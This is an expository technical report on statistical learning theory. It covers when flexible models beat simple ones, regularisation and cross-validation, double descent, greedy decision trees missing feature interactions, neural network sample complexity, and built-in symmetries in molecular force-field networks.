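The number of features matters far more than these corrections. With 20 features and the same approximation error, the table has 1,048,576 cells and needs about 10.5 million observations to start predicting better than the linear model. A model less flexible than the table can need far fewer. If the linear model's approximation error comes entirely from interactions between pairs of the ten features, adding the 45 pairwise products removes it, and the resulting model starts predicting better than the original linear model at 450 observations.

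The number of days a more flexible model needs to predict better than the straight line also depends on the range of the inputs. Over the town's full range of temperatures, the line fits so poorly that the quadratic beats it almost as soon as there are enough days to fit both. Between 25 °C and 35 °C, where the line's approximation error is only about 0.6, the quadratic needs about 45 days to beat it and the 15th-degree polynomial needs about 630.

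A nonparametric learner's error beyond noise is roughly Cn^(−2s/(2s+d)), where n is the sample size, s is the number of derivatives the true function has, d is the number of inputs, and C depends on the problem. If the simple model has approximation error A and negligible estimation error, the nonparametric learner overtakes it at a sample size of about (C/A)^((2s+d)/2s). For a function with two derivatives, halving A multiplies that sample size by 2.8 with two inputs and by 64 with 20. If the simple model is compared with a correct parametric model instead, halving A only doubles it. With many inputs, a slightly misspecified model can therefore predict better than a nonparametric learner at any realistic sample size.

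A simulation in the course notes *Testing Parametric Regression Models with Nonparametric Smoothers* (2011) shows such a crossing with one input. The regression function is 0.2 + 0.5(1 + sin(x)/10)x for x between 0 and 3, which is nearly straight, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.15. On average over many simulated samples, a straight line predicted new outcomes slightly better than a kernel smoother until the sample size reached just under 500. The smoother has to use some of the data to estimate the curve's shape, which the linear model assumes in advance.

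Le and Clarke (2020, *In praise of partially interpretable predictors*) accept that a simple approximation can beat a correct but complex model in small samples, but add that the simple model loses this advantage if it has too many parameters. With one input and n observations, a smoother's error falls as n^(−4/5) and a correct linear model's error falls as 1/n, but the linear model's error is also proportional to its number of coefficients.

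### Choosing the flexibility from the data

In practice, the analyst knows neither A nor C and so cannot calculate the crossing. Training error cannot be used instead, because it is nearly always lowest for the most flexible option. With k = 1, for example, each day is its own nearest neighbour, so the training error is zero.

Cross-validation instead estimates the error on new cases. The analyst divides the data into, say, five parts, fits the model to four of them and measures its error on the fifth. The analyst repeats this until each part has been held out once, then averages the five errors. Comparing these averages across window widths, penalties or model classes shows which one predicts best.

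If each part is a single observation, Tibshirani and Wasserman give a shortcut for splines and least squares that needs only one fit instead of n. If an observation has weight Sᵢᵢ in its own prediction, dividing its ordinary residual by 1 − Sᵢᵢ gives the error the model would have made on it when fitted to the other observations. For example, a residual of 4 and a weight of 0.2 give a held-out error of 5.

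With large samples, choosing the flexibility this way loses little accuracy. *Spline Smoothing and Optimal Rates of Convergence in Nonparametric Regression Models* (Speckman, 1985) shows that a variant called generalized cross-validation lets splines reach the optimal rate when the analyst knows neither the noise variance nor a bound on the size of the function's derivatives. The proof assumes normally distributed noise. Kohler and Krzyżak note that an analyst who doesn't know the function's smoothness can set their estimator's flexibility by splitting the sample, and the estimator keeps its rate.

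Near a crossing, cross-validation slightly favours the simpler model because it fits each model to only part of the data. With 12,000 observations in the ten-feature example, five-fold cross-validation fits each model to 9,600, which is below the crossing at about 11,300. It will therefore tend to choose the linear model, although the table would predict slightly better when fitted to all the data. This choice adds little prediction error, since the two models have similar errors near the crossing.

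Regularisation avoids having to choose one model or the other. It adds a penalty to the fitting criterion so that the model uses its flexibility only where the data support it. Ridge regression, a common version, penalizes the sum of the squared coefficients:

minimize Σ(Yᵢ − βᵀXᵢ)² + λΣβⱼ².

The table of 1,024 averages is equivalent to a regression with an intercept, ten separate effects and 1,013 products of features, with each feature coded as +1 or −1. If the penalty applies only to the products, a very large λ gives the linear model and λ = 0 gives the full table. When every combination occurs equally often, the penalty multiplies each product's coefficient by n/(n + λ). The expected error is lowest at λ = 1,013σ²/A = 10,130, which equals the crossing point.

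| Observations | Linear model | Full table | Table with the best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.106 | 0.512 | 0.089 |
| 10,130 | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.051 |
| 50,000 | 0.100 | 0.020 | 0.017 |

These are expected errors beyond noise. At the crossing, the best penalty halves every interaction coefficient, and the resulting error is half that of either alternative. The best penalty does not depend on the sample size, so the same penalty takes the model from nearly linear to nearly unrestricted as data accumulate. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) derives the same formula for ridge regression with independent normal inputs, where the best penalty is the number of coefficients times the noise variance, divided by the sum of the squared true coefficients. An analyst who does not know these quantities can choose λ by cross-validation,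 which loses some accuracy.

Wilson compared the penalized 15th-degree polynomial from the first section with a quadratic and an unpenalized 15th-degree polynomial on three curves of varying complexity. The penalized polynomial predicted at least as well as the other two at every sample size. This is good evidence for combining a broad model class with a preference for simple rules, though the preference has to suit the problem. For example, a penalty on high powers would help less if the true curve had many sharp turns.

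Another option is to average the predictions of a linear model and a smoother. Le and Clarke choose the weights by cross-validation, a method called stacking, and prove that adding stacking to a smoother never worsens its convergence rate. In their examples with realistic sample sizes, such combinations predicted better than purely linear or purely nonparametric methods.

### Why parameter counts can mislead

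The crossing formula uses the number of parameters to measure flexibility. This works for unpenalized least squares when there are many more observations than parameters. It fails for the penalized table, which has 1,024 coefficients at every value of λ but can behave like a model with 11 coefficients. It fails even more badly for overparameterized models, which have more parameters than observations.

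When a linear regression with p independent, normally distributed features and a correct functional form is fitted to n observations with noise variance σ², its expected estimation error is σ²p/(n − p − 1). This is close to pσ²/n when p is small but grows without limit as p approaches n. Once p exceeds n, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the training data perfectly. The usual choice is the set whose squared coefficients have the smallest sum, and the part of the error due to noise is then σ²n/(p − n − 1), which falls as p grows. With 100 observations and a noise variance of 1, the error due to noise is about 1 for 50 features, 10 for 90, 11 for 110 and 0.11 for 1,000.

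Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, used the term "double descent" for a pattern in which test error falls, rises to a peak and then falls again as parameters are added. The peak lies at the interpolation threshold, where the model first has enough parameters to fit every training point. In one experiment, they classified handwritten digits by least squares on randomly generated features, with 10,000 training images. With 10,000 features, the model was no better than guessing. With many more, it was more accurate than the best model below the threshold.

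The proposed explanation is that a model at the threshold can fit the data exactly, noise included, in only one way, which usually requires huge coefficients. A larger model class contains many exact fits, some much smoother. In a small example with ten data points, the size of the coefficient vector fell from about 695 with 40 features to about 159 with 4,000. Adding parameters made the chosen curve simpler because the fitting method selects for small coefficients.

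A second descent does not always lead to a good model. In the linear example, the preference for small coefficients also shrinks the real effects. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that, with enough excess features, the error of such a regression approaches that of a model that always predicts zero. It attributes double descent mainly to variance and describes it as consistent with the bias-variance decomposition.

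Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, argue that test error still follows a U-shaped curve if flexibility is measured properly. They re-examined Belkin and colleagues' experiments with trees, boosting and linear regression, and found that in each experiment the method of adding parameters changed at the peak in test error. The tree experiment, for example, first gave a single tree more leaves and then averaged more full-grown trees. Averaging trees raises the number of parameters but makes the predictions smoother. Curth and colleagues could move or remove the peak by switching methods earlier or later.

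They also propose a better way to count parameters. When a prediction is a weighted sum of the n training outcomes, they define the effective number of parameters as n times the sum of the squared weights, averaged over new inputs. For k-nearest neighbours, this is n/k. In all three experiments, the effective number stopped rising at the peak in test error, and plotting test error against it gave ordinary U-shaped curves. Their study did not cover deep neural networks.

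For those networks, *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) and Wilson favour a different measure, effective dimensionality, which is roughly the number of directions in parameter space that the data determine. In Wilson's tests on an image classifier, both this measure and the test error rose up to the threshold and then fell. He thinks the same explanation applies to linear models. Curth and colleagues disagree because they find that in linear regression the measure does not fall once parameters outnumber observations.

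Researchers agree more about how to avoid the peak. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that, with the best ridge penalty, neither more data nor a larger model increases the expected error in certain linear models. Without a penalty, more data can increase the error. In their example with 500 input variables, the error rises as the sample size approaches 500, then falls. A well-chosen penalty also reduced the peak in neural networks. However, they give a counterexample to a general guarantee, with unusual inputs and uneven noise, in which more data increases the error even with the best penalty.

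Averaging many fitted networks also reduces the peak. Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, trained image classifiers of different widths after replacing 20% of the training labels with random ones. Individual networks showed the usual peak, but an average over eight randomized training runs, meant to approximate averaging all the networks that plausibly fit the data, had no pronounced peak. They then made every label random, so that the best possible prediction gives each of the ten classes a probability of one tenth, for a loss of 2.30. Near the threshold, the average matched that loss, while individual networks had a loss of 8.66. Much of the peak therefore seems to come from relying on a single fit to noisy data when many different fits are possible.

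Double descent may matter little for many modern systems. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) observes that it generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size, and suggests that early stopping and similar forms of regularisation may be the reason. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) reports rigorous theoretical results for linear regression, random features and kernel methods, but no complete account for deep networks. For deep networks, error on held-out data is a safer guide to the right amount of flexibility than the number of parameters.

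## Why trees and neural networks can still miss interactions

Decision trees and neural networks can represent interactions that no analyst has listed in advance, but both are fitted in small steps, each chosen to reduce the error on the training data. When an interaction shows no effect until several features are considered together, the early steps towards it reduce the error little or not at all, so training can miss it. The resulting optimisation error can be as large as the error of a badly misspecified model, even when the data are sufficient to identify an accurate rule.

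### How a tree grows

A regression tree sorts cases into groups by asking yes-or-no questions about single features, and predicts the average outcome in each final group, or leaf. Finding the best set of questions is computationally infeasible, so the standard algorithm, CART (Classification and Regression Trees), is greedy, meaning it picks the best next question without considering what could follow. As Klusowski (2021) describes in *Universal Consistency of Decision Trees in High Dimensions*, CART starts with all the cases in one group and tries every feature and threshold. It chooses the split with the smallest sum of squared differences between the outcomes and the average on their side, then repeats this within each new group until it meets a stopping rule, such as a maximum depth.

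If every feature is either +1 or −1, each feature offers only one split. That split reduces the outcome's variance within the group by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between the feature and the outcome in that group, so CART chooses the feature most strongly correlated with the outcome there.

### A product among irrelevant features

Suppose there are 1,000 features, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the outcome is x₁x₂, the product of the first two. Whether x₁ is +1 or −1, the outcome is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so splitting on x₁ leaves the average outcome at zero in both groups, as would splitting on an irrelevant feature. In a finite sample, every feature has some small correlation with the outcome by chance, and CART splits on the feature with the strongest correlation. The first split therefore falls on x₁ or x₂ in about 2 of every 1,000 samples.

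If the tree does split on x₁, the difficulty disappears in that branch. Among cases with x₁ = +1 the outcome equals x₂, so the next split is on x₂ and the fit is perfect. But each split roughly halves the data, so a million cases allow only about 20 splits in a row. Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*, prove that the path to a given case's leaf includes x₁ or x₂ with probability at most

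2(log₂ n + 2)/(d − 1),

where n is the number of cases. For a million cases and 1,000 features, this is 4.4%. On all other paths the prediction is unrelated to the true value, so the tree's expected error beyond noise is at least 95.6% of the variance of the regression function. Always predicting the overall average would do about as well.

The sample size needed to avoid this grows exponentially with the number of features. Under the bound, the error is at least half the variance for samples of up to 8.4 million with 101 features, and up to 280 trillion with 201.

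The proof compares the tree with one grown after deleting x₁ from the data. Without x₁, the remaining features are independent of the outcome, so CART picks them in random order. CART scores each feature using only that feature and the outcome, so deleting x₁ doesn't change the other scores. The two trees therefore make the same splits along a path until the original splits on x₁. A similar comparison with a tree grown without x₂ shows that the original rarely splits on x₁. The argument covers any greedy algorithm that scores features one at a time, as well as random forests, which average many trees, each grown on a resampled dataset with a random subset of features available at each split.

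A greedy tree would probably miss the interacting pair even with a million cases, although an exhaustive search could find it from 30 noise-free cases. The 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs, and a computer can check them all. With 30 cases, the chance that at least one wrong pair has a product that matches every outcome is less than 1 in 2,000.

### The merged-staircase property

Any function of ±1 features can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of products of those features (a single feature counts as a product). The function has the merged-staircase property if the products with nonzero weights can be ordered so that each adds at most one feature that no earlier product contains. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz introduced this condition in *The merged-staircase property* (2022) to study neural networks, and Tan and colleagues showed that it also governs greedy trees.

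| Regression function | Has the property? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂ | Yes | The product brings in no new feature |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | Yes | Each term brings in one |
| x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | Yes | The product brings in only x₃ |
| x₁x₂ | No | It brings in two at once |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ | No | x₃x₄ brings in two at once |

If the regression function lacks the property, a greedy tree needs a sample that grows exponentially with the number of features, d, to predict well. If the function has the property and its coefficients avoid certain exact cancellations, a sample proportional to 2ʳ log d is enough, where r is the number of features that affect the outcome. Going from a thousand features to a million then only doubles the required sample. An exhaustively optimised tree needs a sample roughly proportional to 2ʳ log d whether or not the function has the property.

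In the function x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, the terms x₁ and x₂ help a tree find the interaction x₁x₂x₃. Before any split, x₁ and x₂ are equally correlated with the outcome, and x₃ is uncorrelated with it. If the tree splits on x₁ first, one branch develops as follows.

| Group | Function within the group | Features with a visible effect | Variance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | x₁ and x₂ | 3 |
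| x₁ = +1 | 1 + x₂ + x₂x₃ | x₂ | 2 |
| x₁ = +1, x₂ = +1 | 2 + x₃ | x₃ | 1 |
| x₁ = +1, x₂ = +1, x₃ = +1 | 3 | none | 0 |

The other branches work the same way, and the tree ends with eight leaves and no approximation error. A linear model that included all pairwise products would still have an approximation error of 1, because x₃ matters only in combination with both other features.

Relations that meet Dawes's condition, in which each feature pushes the outcome in one direction, always have the property. If raising a feature sometimes raises the outcome and never lowers it, the feature has a positive average effect, both overall and in any group where it still matters. The "both present" outcome from the earlier comparison of linear rules meets this condition. Greedy trees miss the "exactly one present" outcome, which the best linear rule also could not predict at all. When the features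 are coded as ±1, this outcome is a constant minus a multiple of x₁x₂.

Even when each feature has an effect on its own, that effect can be too small to detect easily. If the outcome is 1 only when all r features are present, each feature's own coefficient is 2⁻ʳ. Tan and colleagues show that a greedy tree then needs about 4ʳ cases, while an exhaustively optimised tree needs about 2ʳ, ignoring smaller factors. With ten features, the greedy tree needs roughly a million cases and the optimised tree roughly a thousand.

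The function x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ has the property but allows the kind of cancellation that the theorem excludes. If the tree splits on x₁ first, the second and third terms cancel among cases with x₁ = −1. This leaves −1 + x₂x₃, in which neither x₂ nor x₃ has an effect on its own. Changing the coefficient of x₂ slightly would prevent the cancellation.

Tan and colleagues also tested how small an effect of x₁ alone is enough to guide the tree. They grew trees for x₁x₂ + αx₁ with 10 to 50 features and up to 32,768 cases. The required sample grew exponentially with the number of features when α = 0, but not when α = 0.02 and there was no noise, even though αx₁ then contributes only 0.04% of the variance. The sample still has to be well above 2,500 for such an effect to stand out from chance correlations, which are typically around 1/√n. More generally, Tan and colleagues prove that the required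 sample grows at least as fast as 1/α² until it reaches the exponential bound.

### What uniform binary inputs leave out

These theorems assume independent features that take two values equally often, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that this is unlikely to describe any real dataset. Because the two values are equally common, neither x₁ nor x₂ is correlated with the product x₁x₂. If each were +1 in 60% of cases instead, x₁ would have a correlation of about 0.2 with x₁x₂, and a thousand cases would usually be enough for CART to detect it, even among 1,000 features.

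The number of irrelevant features also matters. With only ten features, a tree that splits on all of them, in any order, becomes the table of 1,024 averages from the previous section, so it needs only enough cases to fill the table.

A tree can choose among many thresholds on a continuous feature. In the town with the U-shaped demand curve, a split at 20 °C would gain nothing, because demand averages about 43 megawatts on both sides. An ordinary tree would instead split near 6 °C or 34 °C and remove 31% of the curve's variance. Tan and colleagues prove that a tree restricted to midpoint splits can fail even on a symmetric arch in one feature. Free choice of threshold doesn't help, though, when the target is x₁x₂ and the two features are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, because the average of x₁x₂ is then zero at every value of either feature.

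Interactions among features that don't predict the outcome individually are probably uncommon in practice, since tree ensembles are among the most accurate methods for medium-sized tabular datasets. But if an analyst has reason to expect such an interaction, a tree's failure to find it is weak evidence that it is absent.

### What gradient descent learns quickly and slowly

A two-layer neural network computes many weighted sums of the features, passes each through a nonlinear function, and takes a weighted sum of the results. Stochastic gradient descent adjusts all the weights together, whereas a tree splits on one feature at a time, but both depend on signals that appear early in training.

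Abbe and colleagues studied very wide two-layer networks trained with small steps, using each example once. With a sample proportional to the number of inputs, d, these networks can learn functions with the merged-staircase property, apart from those with exceptional coefficients, but not functions without it. For example, they can learn x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ but not x₁x₂x₃ alone. A linear method applied to any fixed set of transformed features needs a sample of at least order d³ for either function. The network does better on the first function because it adapts its weights as it learns each term. Learning the x₁ term increases the weights on x₁, which makes x₁x₂ easier to detect, and learning x₁x₂ then makes x₁x₂x₃ easier to detect.

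With more training, networks can also learn functions that lack the property. The time required depends on the leap, the largest number of new features that any product adds when the products are ordered to make this number as small as possible. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, conjecture that a function with leap L takes about d^(L−1) steps, or about d steps if L = 1. They prove a version of this for normally distributed inputs and a modified training procedure. Each step uses a new example, so the number of steps is also the number of examples needed.

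| Regression function | Leap | Greedy tree | Two-layer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | log d | d |
| x₁x₂ | 2 | exponential in d | d |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | exponential in d | d² |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 4 | exponential in d | d³ |
| x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 2 | exponential in d | d |

The last two columns show how the required sample grows with the number of features, omitting logarithmic factors for the network. If the conjecture holds, trees need far less data than networks when the relevant features can be detected one at a time, and far more when they can't. For the first function, going from a thousand features to a million doubles the tree's sample but multiplies the network's by a thousand. In the last two rows, adding the intermediate term x₁x₂ to the product of four features reduces the network's required sample from order d³ to order d.

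For x₁x₂ itself, the result does not depend on the conjecture. Glasgow (2023), in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proved that ordinary training of both layers together learns it from about d examples, up to logarithmic factors. Kernel methods, which use fixed transformations of the features, need about d². At first the network's output is small and its units develop almost independently. In many of them, the weights on x₁ and x₂ grow exponentially. The second layer then amplifies those units, which makes them grow faster. The proof also holds if x₁ and x₂ are replaced by weighted sums of many features. A tree would struggle with such sums even if it searched exhaustively, because each split uses one feature and each path can include only a few.

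A network's error can stay flat for most of the time it takes to learn a product of features. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network to find products of two to four features among 10 to 30. For nearly all of them, the error on new data stayed near chance for a long time and then fell rapidly. They show that the weights move steadily towards the right features during the plateau. If training were a random search, some runs should have succeeded very early, and none did. An analyst who stops training because the error is flat may therefore wrongly conclude that the network cannot learn the relation, or that there is nothing to learn.

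More data does not always help within a fixed training time. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) compared simple layered networks with Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, on predicting products of about half of a given set of features. The simple networks improved steadily with more data on the harder products. The Transformers were less affected by noisy labels but performed poorly on complex products. In one comparison, a wider Transformer trained for twice as many steps on 30 times as many examples did worse than a narrower one. With large datasets, training accuracy also stayed low, so the cause was slow optimisation rather than overfitting. The results do not show which architecture is better, since Paren's Transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and used different training settings.

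The network column in the table also depends on the training procedure. The conjectured lower limits rest partly on statistical-query arguments, which apply to algorithms that use the data only through approximate averages. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) describes a problem for which such an argument implies a sample size of order d², while gradient methods need only order d. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) reports that reusing examples or changing the loss or learning rate can also alter which functions a network learns quickly. The ordering from small leaps to large ones is better supported than the exact exponents.

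### Where trees waste data

A tree can also do badly when there are no interactions. In *A cautionary tale on fitting decision trees to data from additive models*, Tan, Agarwal and Yu (2021) prove that when the outcome is a sum of smooth effects of r features, the squared error of a single tree cannot fall faster than n^(−2/(r+2)). This is Stone's rate for an arbitrary function of r inputs with one derivative, so the tree gains nothing from additivity. The error of a suitable additive model falls as n^(−2/3) once the sample is large. Halving the error takes the additive model 2.8 times as much data, however many features are relevant, while the tree needs 64 times as much with ten relevant features and 2,048 times as much with twenty.

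Trees use data inefficiently when effects are additive, because each leaf's prediction averages only the cases in that leaf. To approximate a sum of ten effects with four steps for each feature, a tree needs a leaf for every combination of steps, or 4¹⁰ ≈ 1,050,000 leaves. It must then estimate the effect of x₁ separately for each combination of the other features. An additive model with the same steps has 31 coefficients, and every case helps to estimate all ten effects.

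The lower bound holds even for the best possible set of splits, so a better search would not solve this. Greedy search does well at finding the relevant features here. Klusowski proved that, for additive functions with limited total variation, the error of greedy trees goes to zero even if the number of features grows exponentially with the sample size. The error falls slowly because each leaf has so little data.

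The lower bound assumes that one sample determines the splits and another supplies the leaf averages, whereas people usually use the same sample for both. But in simulations with 10 or 20 relevant features out of 50, Tan, Agarwal and Yu found that the error of ordinary trees fell at a similarly slow rate. The error of random forests fell markedly faster, though still more slowly than the best rate for additive functions. Forests probably improved faster because averaging different trees pools information across leaves.

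### Remedies

The simplest way to reveal a hidden interaction is to supply the product as a feature. A greedy tree that can split on x₁x₂ does so immediately and needs no other split. If the analyst doesn't know which pair matters, adding all 499,500 pairwise products of 1,000 features less than doubles the required sample, which grows with the logarithm of the number of features. But each split then takes about 500 times as much computation, and products of three features add another 166 million candidates. Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian note that allowing splits on products of up to k features raises the computation per split to order ndᵏ, while a product of more than k features on its own stays hidden.

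Other algorithms consider features jointly while growing the tree. GUIDE tests pairs of features for interactions before it chooses a split, so it can find x₁x₂ but not a product of three features. A lookahead method judges a split by how good the later splits could be. *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* (2026) gives an example in which a greedy tree splits first on a noise feature, while looking two levels ahead reveals the interaction. Some algorithms optimise the whole tree, but they need a lot of computation and mostly handle classification.

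Randomness can also help trees find interactions. Random Split Random Forests make some splits at random, so they sometimes split on a feature that shows no effect on its own, which reveals the effect of the feature it interacts with. *Consistency of Random Forest Type Algorithms under a Probabilistic Impurity Decrease Condition* (2023) proves that their error goes to zero as the sample grows for a class of functions that includes a pure interaction between two features. In the simulations of *Pure interaction effects unseen by Random Forests* (2024), both they and Interaction Forests, which can split on two features together, predicted considerably better than ordinary forests when such interactions were present. Bayesian additive regression trees also use randomness, proposing random modifications to their trees, but Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian report that this search becomes greedier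 as the sample grows and has trouble with x₁x₂.

Sums of trees suit additive functions better than single trees do. Gradient boosting fits small trees one after another, each to the errors left by the sum of the earlier trees. If every tree has a single split, the sum is an additive model. *Fast Interpretable Greedy-Tree Sums* (2022) proposes growing several trees at once. Each new split can extend any existing tree or start a new one, so separate effects can have separate trees while interacting features share one. Tan, Agarwal and Yu suggest two other ways to share information between leaves: shrinking each leaf's average towards those of the larger groups that contain it, and combining the tree with a linear or additive model. None of these changes helps a greedy tree find x₁x₂, because the first split on either feature still brings no gain.

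## How the right built-in assumptions save data

A learner needs less data when a built-in assumption supplies something it would otherwise have to learn from the data. For example, a tree can be given the product x₁x₂ as an input, or a linear model can leave out all products. How much data this saves depends on how many rules the assumption discourages and how close it is to the truth. A wrong assumption can do more harm if the learner can't override it when the data contradict it.

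### Hard constraints and soft preferences

A built-in assumption can be a hard constraint, which removes some rules from the model class, or a soft preference, which keeps them but makes the learner choose them only if the data support them strongly enough. For example, a linear model rules out interactions, while a ridge penalty on the interaction coefficients only discourages them.

The earlier example with ten binary features and a table of 1,024 averages shows what happens when each is wrong. The noise variance is 1, and leaving out the interactions adds 0.1 to the squared error. Suppose an analyst expects this increase to be only 0.01. Under that assumption, the best ridge penalty would be 101,300, ten times too strong for the actual interactions. The expected errors beyond noise are as follows.

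| Error from omitting interactions | Observations | Linear model | Penalized table | Unrestricted table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.102 |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 0.101 | 0.085 | 0.102 |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 0.100 | 0.028 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 1,000,000 | 0.100 | 0.0017 | 0.0010 |

If there are no interactions, either assumption removes at least 98% of the unrestricted table's error at 10,000 observations. If there are interactions, the linear model's error never falls below 0.1, because more data can't correct a false hard constraint. A false soft preference of this kind delays learning but doesn't prevent it, so the penalized table's error keeps falling, although at 100,000 observations it is still nearly three times the unrestricted table's.

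In Bayesian terms, the ridge penalty amounts to assuming, before seeing any data, that each interaction coefficient comes from a normal distribution centred on zero, with a variance equal to the noise variance divided by the penalty. Such an assumption about which rules are likely is called a prior. Enough data can make a rule the most probable one even if the prior gives it a small probability, but a prior probability of zero acts as a hard constraint because no amount of data can raise it.

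A soft preference, such as a ridge penalty, has less effect as the sample grows if the penalty is fixed, but not if the analyst raises it in proportion to the sample size. In this example, a penalty equal to the number of observations halves every interaction coefficient at any sample size, which leaves a permanent error of 0.025.

### Additive effects plus pairwise interactions

A pairwise model falls between the additive model and the full table. It lets every feature have its own effect and every pair of features interact, but rules out interactions among three or more. In the ten-feature example, it has 56 parameters. If the structure the linear model misses is wholly pairwise, the pairwise model overtakes the linear model at about 450 observations, and the full table never overtakes the pairwise model. With 20 features and the same approximation error, the pairwise model has 211 parameters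 and overtakes the linear model at 1,900 observations, while the full table needs millions to do so.

The pairwise model can be useful even when it is misspecified. Suppose that 0.08 of the linear model's approximation error comes from omitting interactions between pairs of features and 0.02 from omitting interactions among larger groups. By the crossing-point formula, the pairwise model then predicts better than the linear model from about 563 observations, and the table overtakes the pairwise model only at 48,400. Between those sample sizes, the misspecified model predicts better than both the simpler model and the correct one. But if none of the missing structure is pairwise, as when the outcome contains the product x₁x₂x₃ and no other interaction, the 45 extra coefficients only add estimation error.

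A pairwise model approximates some larger interactions well and others poorly. If an outcome is 1 only when three features are all present, and each feature is present half the time, the pairwise model explains 86% of the variance, compared with 43% for the linear model. If the outcome requires ten such features at once, the pairwise model explains only 5%.

For continuous features, the analyst replaces the coefficients with a curve for each feature and a surface for each pair. If the regression function is a sum of smooth functions of at most two features each, a suitable estimator's error can fall at Stone's rate for two inputs, however many features there are. With 20 features and two derivatives, halving the error then takes 2.8 times as much data instead of 64 times. The error still increases with the number of surfaces to estimate.

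Boosted trees with only two levels of splits are a practical version of this model. Each path through such a tree involves at most two features, so the sum of the trees contains no interactions among three or more features. Greedy search can still miss an interaction between two features that have no effect individually.

### Symmetry built into a network

Rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged and rotates the forces on its atoms by the same amount. A network is equivariant to rotations if its predictions follow this rule exactly, whatever its parameters. What it learns from one example therefore applies to every rotated copy of the molecule, while an unconstrained network has to learn the rule from data.

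Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* makes the best-known case for leaving such structure out. Sutton argued from the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision that building in human knowledge helps at first, but general methods that use more computation eventually do better. In this report's terms, an assumption mainly reduces estimation error, which more data would reduce anyway, while any approximation error it introduces remains. An exact symmetry introduces no approximation error, so the objection to it has to be about computing time. Equivariant networks use complicated operations that run slowly, and the same computing time could train a larger unconstrained network on more examples.

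Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, tested whether the advantage of built-in symmetry shrinks with scale. They trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million molecular configurations to predict energies and forces, then fitted power laws to the error on held-out data. The fitted exponents imply the following multipliers.

| Network | Treatment of rotations | Data needed to halve the error | Computation needed to halve the error |
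|---|---|---|---|
| Basic message-passing network | No constraint | 9.4 times | 130 times |
| EGNN | Equivariant vectors | 5.9 times | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles | 4.0 times | 15 times |
| eSEN | Higher-order geometric features | 2.5 times | 5.6 times |

The data column applies when data are the limiting factor, and the computation column applies when the developer balances network size against data. The advantage of the equivariant networks grew with scale. The ranking was the same when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured computation in hours of training, which include the extra time taken by the equivariant networks' slower operations.

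The experiment does not show how much of this advantage comes from symmetry alone. Three numbers describe a rotation, but a molecule with 20 atoms has 60 coordinates, so removing orientation barely reduces the number of inputs. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh acknowledge that fewer dimensions may not explain so large a change in the exponent. They also found that eSEN scaled better when they raised the order of its geometric features from two to four. Since both versions respect rotations exactly, that improvement must come from a richer description of the geometry, which may also explain part of the difference between the four networks.

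They also tried soft versions of the symmetry. In one, they added a penalty for errors on five randomly rotated copies of each molecule. The unconstrained network then used data slightly more efficiently, but each example took six times as much computation, so it did worse for a given amount of computation. In another, they trained on 1% of the data for 100 passes and rotated the molecules at random. This augmentation prevented overfitting, but the gap to eSEN still widened as computation increased. They note that other penalties might work better.

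Other researchers have moved away from hard constraints. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) describes a trend towards data augmentation in large generative models of molecules and materials, because augmentation performs about as well, is simpler to implement and needs less computation. Its main example is AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other biomolecules without the built-in equivariance of AlphaFold 2. These systems use transformers, which the paper finds learn the relevant symmetries efficiently. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh left transformers out because training them on this task was unstable at scale, so their unconstrained baseline may have been weak. Their results are good evidence for building symmetry into message-passing networks that predict forces, but they don't refute Sutton's argument as it applies to transformers.

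A false symmetry causes lasting errors whether it is built into the network or introduced through data augmentation. A network that must give the same label to an image and its upside-down copy cannot distinguish a 6 from a 9. Augmentation causes the same problem even in a network that could represent the difference. If the analyst turns half of the images upside down and keeps their labels, additional 6s supply as many misleading examples as correct ones, so a larger dataset does not correct the error.

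### A theory's prediction as a feature

An analyst with a theory of the outcome can calculate the theory's prediction for each case and supply it to a flexible learner as an extra feature. If the theory is roughly right, the learner only has to estimate corrections to it. A useless theory adds one irrelevant input, which the learner can ignore.

Suppose an engineer believes that the town's electricity demand rises in proportion to how far the temperature is from 20 °C. That assumption gives a V-shaped curve, but the true curve is rounded at the bottom. The best formula of this kind is about 7 megawatts too low at 0 °C, 20 °C and 40 °C. Its approximation error is 8.9, compared with 142.2 for a straight line in temperature. A learner that starts from this formula and corrects it has one sixteenth as much variance left to explain as one that starts from a flat line.

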